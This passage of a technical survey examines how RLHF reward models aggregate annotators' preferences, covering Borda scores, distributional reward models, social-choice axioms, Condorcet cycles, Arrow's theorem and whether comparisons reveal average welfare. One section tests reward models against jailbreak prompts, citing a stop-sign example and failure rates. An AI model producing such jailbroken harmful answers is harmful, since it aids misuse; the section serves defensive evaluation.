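The Borda ranking and the ranking by average utility agreed on most of the Pew questions. Shirali and colleagues suggest this is because the parties often gave similar replies. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on simulated votes from three groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. An ordinary reward model still ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the order of average utility. A method that uses the votes of all three groups on each pair raised this to 93.9%. The figures for DPO were 67.4% and 71.7%, so most of its errors probably had causes other than how it combines the groups' votes.

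Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a condition under which ranking answers by Borda score always gives the same order as ranking them by average utility. A person's deviation on an answer is their utility for it minus the population's average. These deviations must be independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, and the difference between two answers' deviations must have a distribution with no gap around zero. The win rate between two answers then depends only on the difference between their average utilities. An answer with higher average utility does better against every other answer, so its Borda score is higher.

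Random slips can meet this condition, but lasting disagreement usually violates it. Someone who likes brevity will rate all short answers higher than the population does on average, so that person's differences from the average are not independent of one another. And if one answer divides people more than another, the differences do not have the same distribution for both answers.

More generally, the paper shows that an answer's Borda score equals its average percentile, where a person's percentile for an answer is the share of sampled answers that person likes less. If every person's utilities are spread evenly over the same range, percentiles are proportional to utilities, and Borda again agrees with average utility. If utilities follow a bell curve, moving from the average to one standard deviation above it raises the percentile from 50 to 84, but moving from two standard deviations above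 average to four adds only about 2 points.

Percentiles therefore reduce the influence of strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. These customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few students who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it, but the chatbot learns to mention it less. The researchers point out that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous, because a small group with the strongest preferences could then determine the result.

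Training can also err when most people prefer the option with the higher average utility in every pair. In the colour example, suppose the three people who like blue best give it a utility of 1, red 0.2 and green 0, while the other two give red 1, green 0.5 and blue 0. Blue then has the highest average utility at 0.6, followed by red at 0.52 and green at 0.2. The majority prefers the colour with the higher average in every pair, but training still puts red first.

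Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over intense support. It tends to choose compromises to which no group strongly objects, though critics say this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. People often want a compromise from a single system that has to serve everyone. A developer who prefers a different rule has to choose it deliberately, but even routine data processing can change the rule. For example, many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, and training then no longer follows Borda.

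### Predicting a spread of scores

A single score cannot show whether an answer is mediocre for everyone or excellent for some and terrible for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of utilities for each answer. The simpler of their two versions predicts a mean $\bar r(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and assumes a bell curve. The chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $z$ is then

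$$P(y\succ z)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar r(y)-\bar r(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other version divides the range of utilities into fixed levels and predicts a probability for each. Both fit the recorded votes by maximum likelihood.

The spread can't be estimated from a single pair of answers. A 70% win rate fits a gap of 0.74 between the means if both standard deviations are 1, and a gap of 7.4 if both are 10. The method has to estimate the spread from an answer's win rates against many other answers. Suppose a weak answer has a mean of 0, a strong one has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.3. A third answer with a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation wins 88% of comparisons with the weak answer and 12% with the strong one. If its standard deviation is 3 instead, it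 wins 57% and 43%. Its average win rate is 50% in both cases, so standard training would give it the same score.

In a simulation, the researchers numbered the answers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility was its number for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it was twice the number for half of the population and 0 for the other half, so the average utility still equaled the number. Standard training closely followed the Borda score, which drops sharply at 0.8. Answer 1, the best on average, has the same Borda score as answer 0.45. The distributional models predicted a large spread of utilities above 0.8, where people disagreed.

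The main experiment in 2023 used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. For half of these comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The researchers removed this information and measured the share of variation in utility that the model attributes to the answers themselves:

$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\bar r(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\bar r(y)]+\mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}.$$

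For the bell-curve version, $R^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. For the version with fixed levels, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the two sets of instructions lowered $R^2$ in both versions, so the method detected a conflict that nobody had labelled. But a developer couldn't recognise the conflict from a single $R^2$ value, because the version with fixed levels scored 0.53 on the harmlessness data alone, the same as the bell-curve version on the mixture.

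The researchers then tested whether this helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. Many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between being helpful and being harmless. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. For each prompt, the reward models scored a safe answer and a harmful one. The researchers also tried a more cautious approach, in which they scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution instead of the mean.

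| Reward model | Training data | Scores the harmful answer higher | Identifies the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

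Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. When judged by their mean scores, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from scoring answers cautiously, which nearly halved the standard model's failure rate but lowered accuracy on ordinary prompts by two points. The researchers tested the reward models only on existing answers and did not use them to train a chatbot.

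Caution suits this case because harm is a good reason to reject an answer that some annotators like. With the three summaries, the same rule would make the medium one more likely to be chosen, because its worst utility is 1, while the worst for the short and long ones is 0. A cautious system would therefore avoid anything that one group loves and another dislikes, even if it is harmless.

Later work has tried to make the predicted spread more meaningful. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons don't determine the bell-curve model's scale or zero point. Doubling every mean and standard deviation changes neither the predicted votes nor which of two answers the cautious rule prefers. But annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so the scale can differ between prompts, and spreads then can't be compared across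 prompts.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels to each answer, which record whether its utility is above a low and a high threshold. With thresholds of 0 and 1, an answer that passes them with probabilities of 90% and 50% must have a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.78. If the probabilities are 60% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 3.9. The method outperformed the alternatives they tested on four datasets with divided votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, the labels came from other reward models and from language models used as judges, so the scale depends on these models' ratings.

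A bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent two opposed camps. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each step of a rating scale, which allows several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compared its predicted distributions with repeated human ratings and found that the predictions had several peaks more often for answers that people disagreed about more. The human ratings often formed clusters instead of varying slightly around one value.

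All these models treat the utilities of the two answers in a comparison as independent draws, although one person judges both and may like one for the same reason they dislike the other. The models also count slips as part of the spread in utilities, because single anonymous votes are not enough to distinguish slips from lasting disagreement, as Saravanan and colleagues proved.

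## Which properties of fair voting the learned reward keeps

Some requirements on a ranking of answers seem reasonable whatever the annotators value. For example, if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. Such requirements are called axioms in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. A training method that satisfies an axiom does so for every possible set of votes, so the guarantee does not depend on a model of human error.

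### Unanimous preferences

The unanimity axiom, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if every annotator prefers A to B, A scores higher than B. Training satisfies this axiom when the reward model can give each answer any score and the data contain every pair of answers. If every annotator prefers A to B, anyone who ranks B above a third answer also ranks A above that answer, so A has the higher Borda score.

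But a real reward model computes its scores from features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that unanimity can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the theorems of Zhu and colleagues. Their result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and other common convex losses. Four answers are enough to show the problem. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators care only about helpfulness and 30 care only about harmlessness:

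| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 81 |
| B | 20 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 40 |
| D | 81 | 10 |

All 100 prefer A to B. On every other pair the vote is 70 to 30 for the more helpful answer. If the data contain every pair equally often, the best-fitting linear reward is

$$r = 0.0032 \times \text{helpfulness} \;-\; 0.0121 \times \text{harmlessness},$$

which puts A about 0.009 below B.

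The vote between C and D causes this. They are almost equally helpful, yet 70 people prefer D. If the weight on helpfulness were large enough to explain that vote, C and D would score so far above A and B that the model would predict near-unanimous votes for them over A and B, when the real votes are 70 to 30. C and D differ by 30 points on harmlessness, so a negative weight on harmlessness fits the votes better. The unanimous vote between A and B has little effect because they differ by only one point on each feature, so the loss on that pair stays almost the same whatever the weights.

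A gap of 0.009 is harmless in itself, but the same weights apply to every other answer. An answer with 90 points on both features scores 0.44 lower than one with 40 points on both. If the reference policy outputs these two equally often and $\lambda = 0.1$, the trained policy outputs the worse one 99% of the time.

More flexible models can also violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers. Their counterexamples need more answers as the model becomes more flexible. For a polynomial of degree $d$ they use $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. A model that can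 give every answer in the data its ideal score satisfies unanimity on those answers. A large reward model might be able to do this for one prompt, but doing it for many thousands of prompts with the same parameters is harder.

The unanimity axiom rarely applies to large groups of annotators, because they rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore have in mind a case where the voters are the principles of a written constitution, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One answer can easily be better than another on all three, but a reward model that violates unanimity may still score the better answer lower.

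Ge and colleagues fix the problem with a new voting rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule satisfies unanimity because it considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference and that a linear reward can produce. Among these, it favours answers that beat many others by majority vote. But it replaces the loss with a search over rankings, so developers could not use it in their existing training procedure.

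Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. Under a linear reward, the comparison between two answers depends only on the difference between their features, which has a direction and a length. Longer differences and more common directions have more influence on the fit. If the differences in the data cover all directions evenly and have the same length, the learned reward satisfies unanimity, even for pairs of answers not in the data. The theorem assumes that the voters' own rewards are linear and that at least two voters differ.

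With such data, each voter's loss depends only on the length of the learned weight vector and its angle to that voter's weights. If the learned weights get a unanimous preference wrong, we can rotate them, without changing their length, to reduce their angle to every voter's weights at once. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

Training can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length. In the example with four answers, this is enough to make A score above B, with weights of 1.71 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness. In general, the directions matter too, and Hollender and Kraiczy have not worked out how many comparisons it would take to spread them approximately evenly. They also show that an even spread is not enough if the lengths vary.

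### Near-duplicate answers

Developers usually sample the answers for a prompt from a language model, which may express the same idea in many slightly different ways. The number of paraphrases depends on the model and on how developers filter its output, not on what people prefer. Someone could also add paraphrases to influence the result.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define robustness to approximate clones, adapting a criterion that Nicolaus Tideman proposed for elections in 1987. The definition requires a way to measure how far apart two answers are, such as the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents text. A method is robust if, for every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding a new answer within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one changes the scores of all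 the old answers by at most $\delta$ and gives the new answer a score within $\delta$ of the score of the answer it resembles. The definition assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the population, so it does not account for sampling error.

Standard training fails this test because it ranks answers by Borda score, and each copy counts as another opponent. In the earlier example, 70 annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 30 rank them B, C, A, and extra comparisons with C help B. If the data contain each pair equally often, A's score is 0.16 higher than B's. Adding a paraphrase of C that everyone considers equally good makes B's score 0.27 higher than A's. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, the trained policy's odds change from about 5 to 1 in favor of A to 14 to 1 in favor of B. The change is equally large no matter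 how closely the paraphrase resembles C.

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to answers in crowded regions. Imagine drawing a random point from the space of all possible answers. The weight $w(y)$ is the chance that $y$ is the nearest answer in the dataset. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;+\; \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{y} w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

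where $\eta$ is a small positive constant that keeps the scores finite. A close copy takes over part of the original's region, so the two together have about the same weight as the original had alone. The weighted loss is therefore robust to approximate clones, provided that win rates change only gradually from one answer to its neighbours.

The method still ranks answers by Borda score, but it weights each answer by the size of its region instead of its frequency in the data, and that size depends on the chosen measure of distance. Suppose answers lie on a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0.2, B at 0.4 and C at 0.9. Their weights are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, and A scores higher than B. If a different embedding places C at 0.6, the weights become 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, and B scores higher, although nobody has changed their vote. Halpern and colleagues note that developers no longer have to detect duplicates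 but must decide when two answers count as close. An answer with no close neighbours also gets a large weight, even if it is nonsense.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt, using language models to write and annotate the answers. They trained neural networks on two datasets, one of which contained additional near-copies. The copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one.

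### Majority preferences that form a cycle

If 70 of 100 people prefer A to B, many would expect A to score higher. But it is not always possible to follow the majority on every pair. Suppose three groups rank three answers as follows:

- 35 people prefer A to B and B to C.
- 30 people prefer B to C and C to A.
- 35 people prefer C to A and A to B.

A then beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever answer a system gives, at least 65 people would prefer another one.

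*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* by Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. A reward model represents these preferences if it scores one answer above another exactly when most people prefer it. In the example, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. If there are no cycles or ties, the answers can be ranked so that most people prefer each answer to every answer below it, and any scores that decrease down the ranking represent the majority preferences.

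In the example, standard training scores A 0.07 higher than C and 0.13 higher than B, so A comes first although 65 people prefer C to A. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, the trained policy gives A 56% of the time, C 29% and B 15%.

If there is no cycle, suitable scores exist, but training may not find them. In the example with five voters and three colours, there was no cycle and most voters preferred blue to each of the other colours, but training still put red first.

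If three people each rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Liu and colleagues proved that with three or more annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. Their proof uses the Luce model, in which each answer has a weight and people build their rankings from the top, choosing each next answer with probability proportional to its weight. The rankings therefore need not be equally likely.

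A Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer by majority, also becomes rare as the number of answers grows. Liu and colleagues show that for $n$ answers with weights within fixed bounds, the chance that one exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three annotators and almost as fast as $1/n$ with many.

These results overstate the problem for training. They count even a single cycle among hundreds of possible answers, including one made up entirely of poor answers. The model also treats people's rankings as independent draws from one distribution, while real preferences often have more structure. For example, if answers differ only in length and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Length was the most common source of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. A cycle can form only when people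 care about at least two things and weigh them differently.

A reward model with few features may not distinguish the answers in a preference cycle. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Pourpart (2026) call this a trade-off because a richer representation exposes more comparisons that no single score can fit consistently.

### Taking a majority vote before training

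When several annotators judge each pair, a developer can replace their votes with a single label for the majority's choice. Every win rate is then 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda score depends only on how many other answers it beats by majority. Ranking answers by this number is called the Copeland rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that training on such labels follows the Copeland rule, and that the rule satisfies unanimity and puts a Condorcet winner first. If the majority's preferences form a complete ranking, training reproduces it. In the colour example, blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue now comes first.

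However, the labels do not record the size of a majority, so a vote of 70 to 30 gets the same label as a unanimous one. The loss on the colour example therefore keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow, and the developer has to limit the scores or stop training at some point. Otherwise, the policy gives blue almost every time, however strong the drift penalty is, even though two of the five people rank blue last.

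The Copeland rule does not resolve cycles either. In the three-group example, each answer beats one other, so all three get the same score and the trained policy is the same as the reference policy. Near-duplicates can still change the result. If a paraphrase of C is added, B beats both versions of C while A still beats only B, so B ranks first.

Ge and colleagues show that training a linear reward on majority labels reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can express it. But they also prove that every linear rule that uses only majority results must sometimes violate unanimity. A majority label is the same whether the vote was unanimous or 51 to 49, so when no linear reward can satisfy every majority, the rule cannot identify the unanimous preferences it must keep.

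Xiao and colleagues use the Copeland result to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda violates these majority axioms. To save money, developers often collect only one judgment per pair. Each pair's label is then already 0 or 1, and if the data contain every pair, standard training ranks the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels first.

The recorded winner may not be the option the majority of the population prefers, which weakens this explanation. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer A to C, and a different random annotator judges each pair. A wins both comparisons only 49% of the time. Xiao and colleagues themselves describe the agreement with majority axioms seen in practice as largely incidental.

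Following the majority on every pair may also be the wrong aim. Hollender and Kraiczy show that linear rewards fail to follow it even when the comparisons are evenly spread and of equal length, but they doubt that this is a defect. If a share $p$ of the votes comes from one kind of voter and the rest from another, the majority axiom requires the reward to switch completely from one kind's values to the other's as $p$ passes one half, whereas developers may prefer a gradual change.

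### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

The best-known result in social choice theory is about whether any voting rule can satisfy several axioms at once. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1951. Suppose a rule turns people's rankings of three or more alternatives into one group ranking, and meets these conditions:

- It produces a ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
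- The group's order of two alternatives depends only on how each person orders those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that the rule must then be a dictatorship, in which the same person's preferences always decide. A majority vote on each pair meets the unanimity and independence conditions but may produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Borda always produces a ranking (possibly with ties) but violates independence, as when green changed the order of red and blue in the colour example.

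Abhilash Mishra applied such theorems to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) and concluded that no voting procedure can democratically align an AI system with everyone's values. Mishra also used the economist Amartya Sen's theorem that unanimity can conflict with letting each person decide their own private matters. The paper recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users.

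Critics reply that training differs from an election. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig compare the two settings and ask how the differences affect what the classical results mean. Voters in an election choose from a fixed list of candidates, while annotators see only a few of the possible answers. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model must generalise to answers and prompts outside the data, and from the annotators to all users. Training also produces a policy, which can give different answers to the same prompt and does not have to rank them.

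Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that social choice theory can help developers choose a method. For example, they suggest requiring robustness to duplicates because chatbots' answers can be very similar.

The conflict remains despite the difference in inputs. With unlimited comparisons, and when each answer's score can be set freely, training is a rule that turns people's preferences into a group ranking. Arrow's theorem therefore applies, and training violates the independence condition. When the reward must also generalise, a linear reward can violate even unanimity, which every standard voting rule satisfies. Some rules can still be better than others, because the theorem shows only that each must violate a condition for some combination of rankings, and such combinations may be rare. An and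 Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that guarantees for every possible case can rule out methods that work well on realistic data, and can also be too optimistic when circumstances change or people act strategically.

When majority preferences form a cycle, a system that does not have to rank the answers can choose among them at random. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) constructs a policy that satisfies two classical axioms, unanimity and monotonicity (roughly, extra support never hurts an answer). An adjustable setting moves the policy from reflecting the sizes of groups towards always choosing the Condorcet winner.

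Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings. Suppose a developer knew everyone's utility for every answer on a common scale and ranked the answers by average utility. This rule always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, and its order of A and B depends only on people's utilities for A and B. The theorem does not apply to this rule because it covers only rules that ignore how strongly people prefer one answer to another. But a vote for A over B does not record how strong the preference is.

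## Why comparisons do not reveal which answer benefits people most on average

If each annotator votes once and anonymously, even unlimited votes do not determine which answer has the highest average welfare, meaning the highest mean utility over the whole population. This is true even when there are only two answers and everyone chooses exactly by the Bradley–Terry formula with a known choice sharpness.

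### Two populations with the same votes

Let utilities run from 0 to 1 and set $\beta = 10$. Write $\Delta$ for what a person gains from A compared with B, which is negative if B is better for them. This person picks A with probability $\sigma(10\Delta)$. Two very different populations give A 70% of the votes:

- In the uniform population, everyone gains 0.085 from A and picks it with probability 0.7.
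- In the divided population, 80% of people gain about 0.2 from A (0.195, to be exact) and pick it 87.5% of the time. The other 20% lose 1.0 from A and almost never pick it.

In the uniform population, A is better than B by 0.085 on average. In the divided population, A's average gain over B is 0.8 × 0.195 − 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.044, so B is better. Any set of single anonymous votes has the same probability in both populations, so no method can tell the populations apart from such votes.

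The cause is the curve that links utility to choice, which is almost flat for people with strong preferences. Votes measure the average of $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, while the developer wants the average of $\Delta$. Someone who loses 0.5 from A picks it 0.7% of the time, and someone who loses 1.0 picks it 0.005% of the time, so doubling the loss lowers the chance of a vote for A by less than one percentage point. If the chance of picking A were a linear function of $\Delta$, $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Delta$, A would win 54% of votes in the uniform population and 48% in the divided one, and the better answer would win in both. Halpern and colleagues point out that votes reliably identify the better answer only if the link is a straight line.

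A 70% vote is still evidence for A. With $\beta = 10$, it is consistent with any average gain from A between −0.05 and 0.59, and most of that range is positive.

Shirali and colleagues proved the impossibility for any continuous model of choice, extending earlier proofs by Siththaranjan and colleagues and by Procaccia and colleagues. In the worst case, no algorithm ranks answers by average utility better than random guessing. One of their proofs multiplies everyone's utilities by 100 and adds 99 indifferent people for each original person. The averages stay the same, but at least 99% of voters now choose at random, so the vote is close to 50–50 whichever answer is better. This proof requires utilities without an upper limit, but the two populations above show that the problem remains on a scale from 0 to 1.

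Comparisons can fail to identify the best policy even when only one person's preferences matter. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two policies that differ on two prompts, each giving the better answer to one of them. Comparing answers to the same prompt shows which policy does better on each, but not whether the gain on one prompt outweighs the loss on the other. The proof assumes that the data record only which answer is better. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, how often they contradict themselves also gives some information about how much better one answer is than the other.

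### Targets that comparisons can define

Now suppose the developer knows every group's choice probabilities exactly, for every pair of answers. Adding a constant to all of one group's utilities changes none of these probabilities, so the data never fix the constants. A target is well defined only if it ranks the answers in the same order whatever the constants are. Shirali and colleagues proved that such a target has to rank answers by a weighted sum of the groups' utilities. (An increasing function of that sum, such as its exponential, gives the same ranking.)

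The result assumes that the target scores an answer using only the groups' utilities for that answer. It also assumes that the answers vary enough for these utilities to take every value in some interval, and that the score changes continuously, or always in the same direction, as utilities rise. Because the constants can shift a group's utilities up or down by any amount, the order of two answers can depend only on the gap between their utilities in each group. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and a continuous rule consistent with this is linear.

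Average welfare gives everyone equal weight. Shirali and colleagues consider equal weighting the natural choice, although they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

The theorem rules out maximin, the rule that picks the answer under which the worst-off group does best. In an example with two groups of equal size, the second version of their utilities adds 0.5 to every utility for group 1 and subtracts 0.5 from every utility for group 2.

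| | A, first version | B, first version | A, second version | B, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Group 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Worst-off group | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Annotators make the same choices in both versions, but maximin and Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' utilities, both pick B in the first version and A in the second. A's average utility is 0.05 higher than B's in both.

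A developer who cares about the worst-off group can avoid this problem by measuring each group's loss relative to its own favourite answer. In both versions, group 1 loses 0.3 if the system gives A and group 2 loses 0.4 if it gives B, so the rule that minimises the largest loss always picks A. The theorem does not cover this rule because the rule also uses a group's utility for other answers.

So average welfare is a well-defined target if the developer can see each group's choices separately. Anonymous votes mix these choices, which means the developer needs either other data or stronger assumptions.

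### Two judgments from the same annotator

Repeated judgments, which can separate noise from lasting disagreement, also tell the uniform population from the divided one. But they do not determine the average. The last two populations in this table agree on both the vote and the rate of self-contradiction:

| Population (β = 10) | Win rate of A | Annotators who contradict themselves when asked twice | Average gain from A |
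|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 0.085 | 70% | 42% | 0.085 |
| 80% gain 0.195, 20% lose 1.0 | 70% | 17.5% | −0.044 |
| 60% gain 0.42, 40% lose 0.10 | 70% | 17.5% | 0.21 |

Shirali and colleagues use paired judgments for an approximation. Let $m$ be the mean of $\beta\Delta$ across people and $V$ its variance. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big] \approx \sigma(m) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V.$$

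Standard training keeps only the term $\sigma(m)$. Their first-order correction to DPO keeps both terms, which requires an estimate of $V$. They proved that no estimator of the usual kind, which minimises a sum of losses over single labels, can recover $V$ from anonymous data. If the dataset links pairs of labels from the same person, even without identifying that person, a second model can learn how likely one person is to give both labels. The developer can use this model to calculate the variance of choice probabilities between people, then divide it by $\sigma'(m)^2$ to estimate $V$. The linked labels may come from different prompts, but the formula applies the second model to the same comparison twice, so that model has to generalise well.

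Suppose half of all people gain 0.2 from A and half lose 0.1, so the average gain is 0.05. With $\beta = 10$, A wins 57% of votes. Standard training gives an estimated gain of 0.030, and the corrected version gives 0.051. The approximation works here because people's gaps do not differ too much. It can fail badly when they do. It also has to give the same answer for the last two populations in the table, although B is better in one and A in the other.

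The researchers tested the correction in a simulation with three groups that favoured different positions on a circle of 40 answers. Ordinary DPO led to a compromise in the middle, while the answers with the highest average utility lay on either side of it. The correction moved the policy towards those better answers at the strength the theory prescribes. Making it stronger than that helped further, which suggests that the terms the approximation leaves out mattered.

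### When utilities depend on known features

One anonymous vote per person can be enough to find the answer with the highest average utility if utilities have a simple structure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that each person's weight vector has length 1. One comparison per person then identifies the average weights, and therefore the average utility of every answer. Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights. The number of people needed to estimate any one moment of that distribution, such as its variance, to within $\varepsilon$ grows only polynomially in the number of features and in $1/\varepsilon$.

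One comparison per person can be enough to recover the population's mean weights if people always pick the answer they prefer, the questions cover all directions in feature space evenly, and everyone's weight vector has the same length. Each vote gives a difference in features from the rejected answer to the chosen one. Over many questions, one person's differences average out to a vector along that person's weights, and this vector has the same length for everybody. Averaging over the population therefore gives the mean weights up to a constant. The result depends heavily on the assumption that weight vectors have equal length, which excludes a minority who care five times as much as everyone else about everything.

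If people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula and their utilities are linear in an answer's features, comparing similar answers can show which is better on average, because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps in utility. In the divided population, suppose answer C's features lie a tenth of the way from B's to A's. Compared with B, C gives 80% of people 0.0195 more utility and 20% of people 0.1 less. C wins 49.3% of votes against B, so the vote correctly favors B, which has the higher average utility. However, establishing so small a lead with 95% confidence takes about 17,000 votes. Annotators who barely see a difference may also choose by length or position, and a bias of one percentage point toward C would reverse the result.

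### Choosing the best of three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also assume linear utilities but let some people care more than others. If half the population has weights $\theta$ and the other half $-\theta$, the population splits evenly on every comparison whatever $\theta$ is, so comparisons do not identify the distribution of weights. The average weight in this example is always zero, but the spread of preferences depends on $\theta$ and cannot be recovered from the comparisons. A developer needs to know the spread for any target that depends on how much worse off an answer makes the people it harms.

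One choice among three answers per person does identify the distribution. Suppose half of all people gain 0.2 with each step from a short to a medium to a long answer, and the other half lose 0.2 with each step. People then split 50–50 on every pair of lengths, as they would if nobody cared about length. But when they choose among all three with $\beta = 10$, only 12% pick the medium answer, compared with 33% if nobody cared.

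The proof comes from econometrics. It assumes that features vary in every direction around zero, that people's weights are independent of which answers they see, and that very large weights are rare enough. It also assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula extended to three options.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. Their algorithm sorts users into types and trains a policy for each. For both opposite types, it predicted 58% of preferences correctly when users chose among three answers. With comparisons, it predicted 52% for one and 55% for the other. For the remaining type, accuracy was higher with comparisons, at 65% against 63%. Policies trained on a large dataset with the users' true types reached 71% to 77%. The theoretical result, which concerns unlimited data,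 therefore made only a modest difference in practice.

Many comparisons from each person would also identify that person's weights, but this takes at least as many different comparisons as the model has features. With 4,096 features, each annotator would have to judge at least 4,096 different pairs, and judge each pair enough times to estimate the probability that they prefer one answer to the other.

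In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) use no features. They model a person's utilities for $n$ answers as a draw from a joint normal distribution, in which someone who likes one answer may be more likely to like another. They prove that pairwise comparisons always fit infinitely many such distributions, whereas choices of the best of three answers determine the means and correlations up to a common shift and scale.

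The bell curve is a strong assumption when the goal is to compare averages. It makes the gap between two answers symmetric around its mean, so the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average. This rules out the divided population, in which many people gain a little and a few lose a lot. Under this model, comparisons alone are therefore enough to rank answers by their averages, and choices among three add the sizes of the gaps and the correlations.

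Estimating all of this to within $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ judgments, or 10,000 for ten answers and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants. The number of judgments proven sufficient for the algorithm has a further factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three answers. Halving $\gamma$ raises that number about 17-million-fold, though the algorithm may need far fewer. On a dataset in which everyone ranked the same types of sushi, the model predicted 68% of choices correctly when trained on choices among three and 65% when trained on comparisons, while a model with one shared utility function reached 66%. On film ratings from Netflix, the shared-utility model did as well as the one trained on choices among three.

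### How long people take to decide

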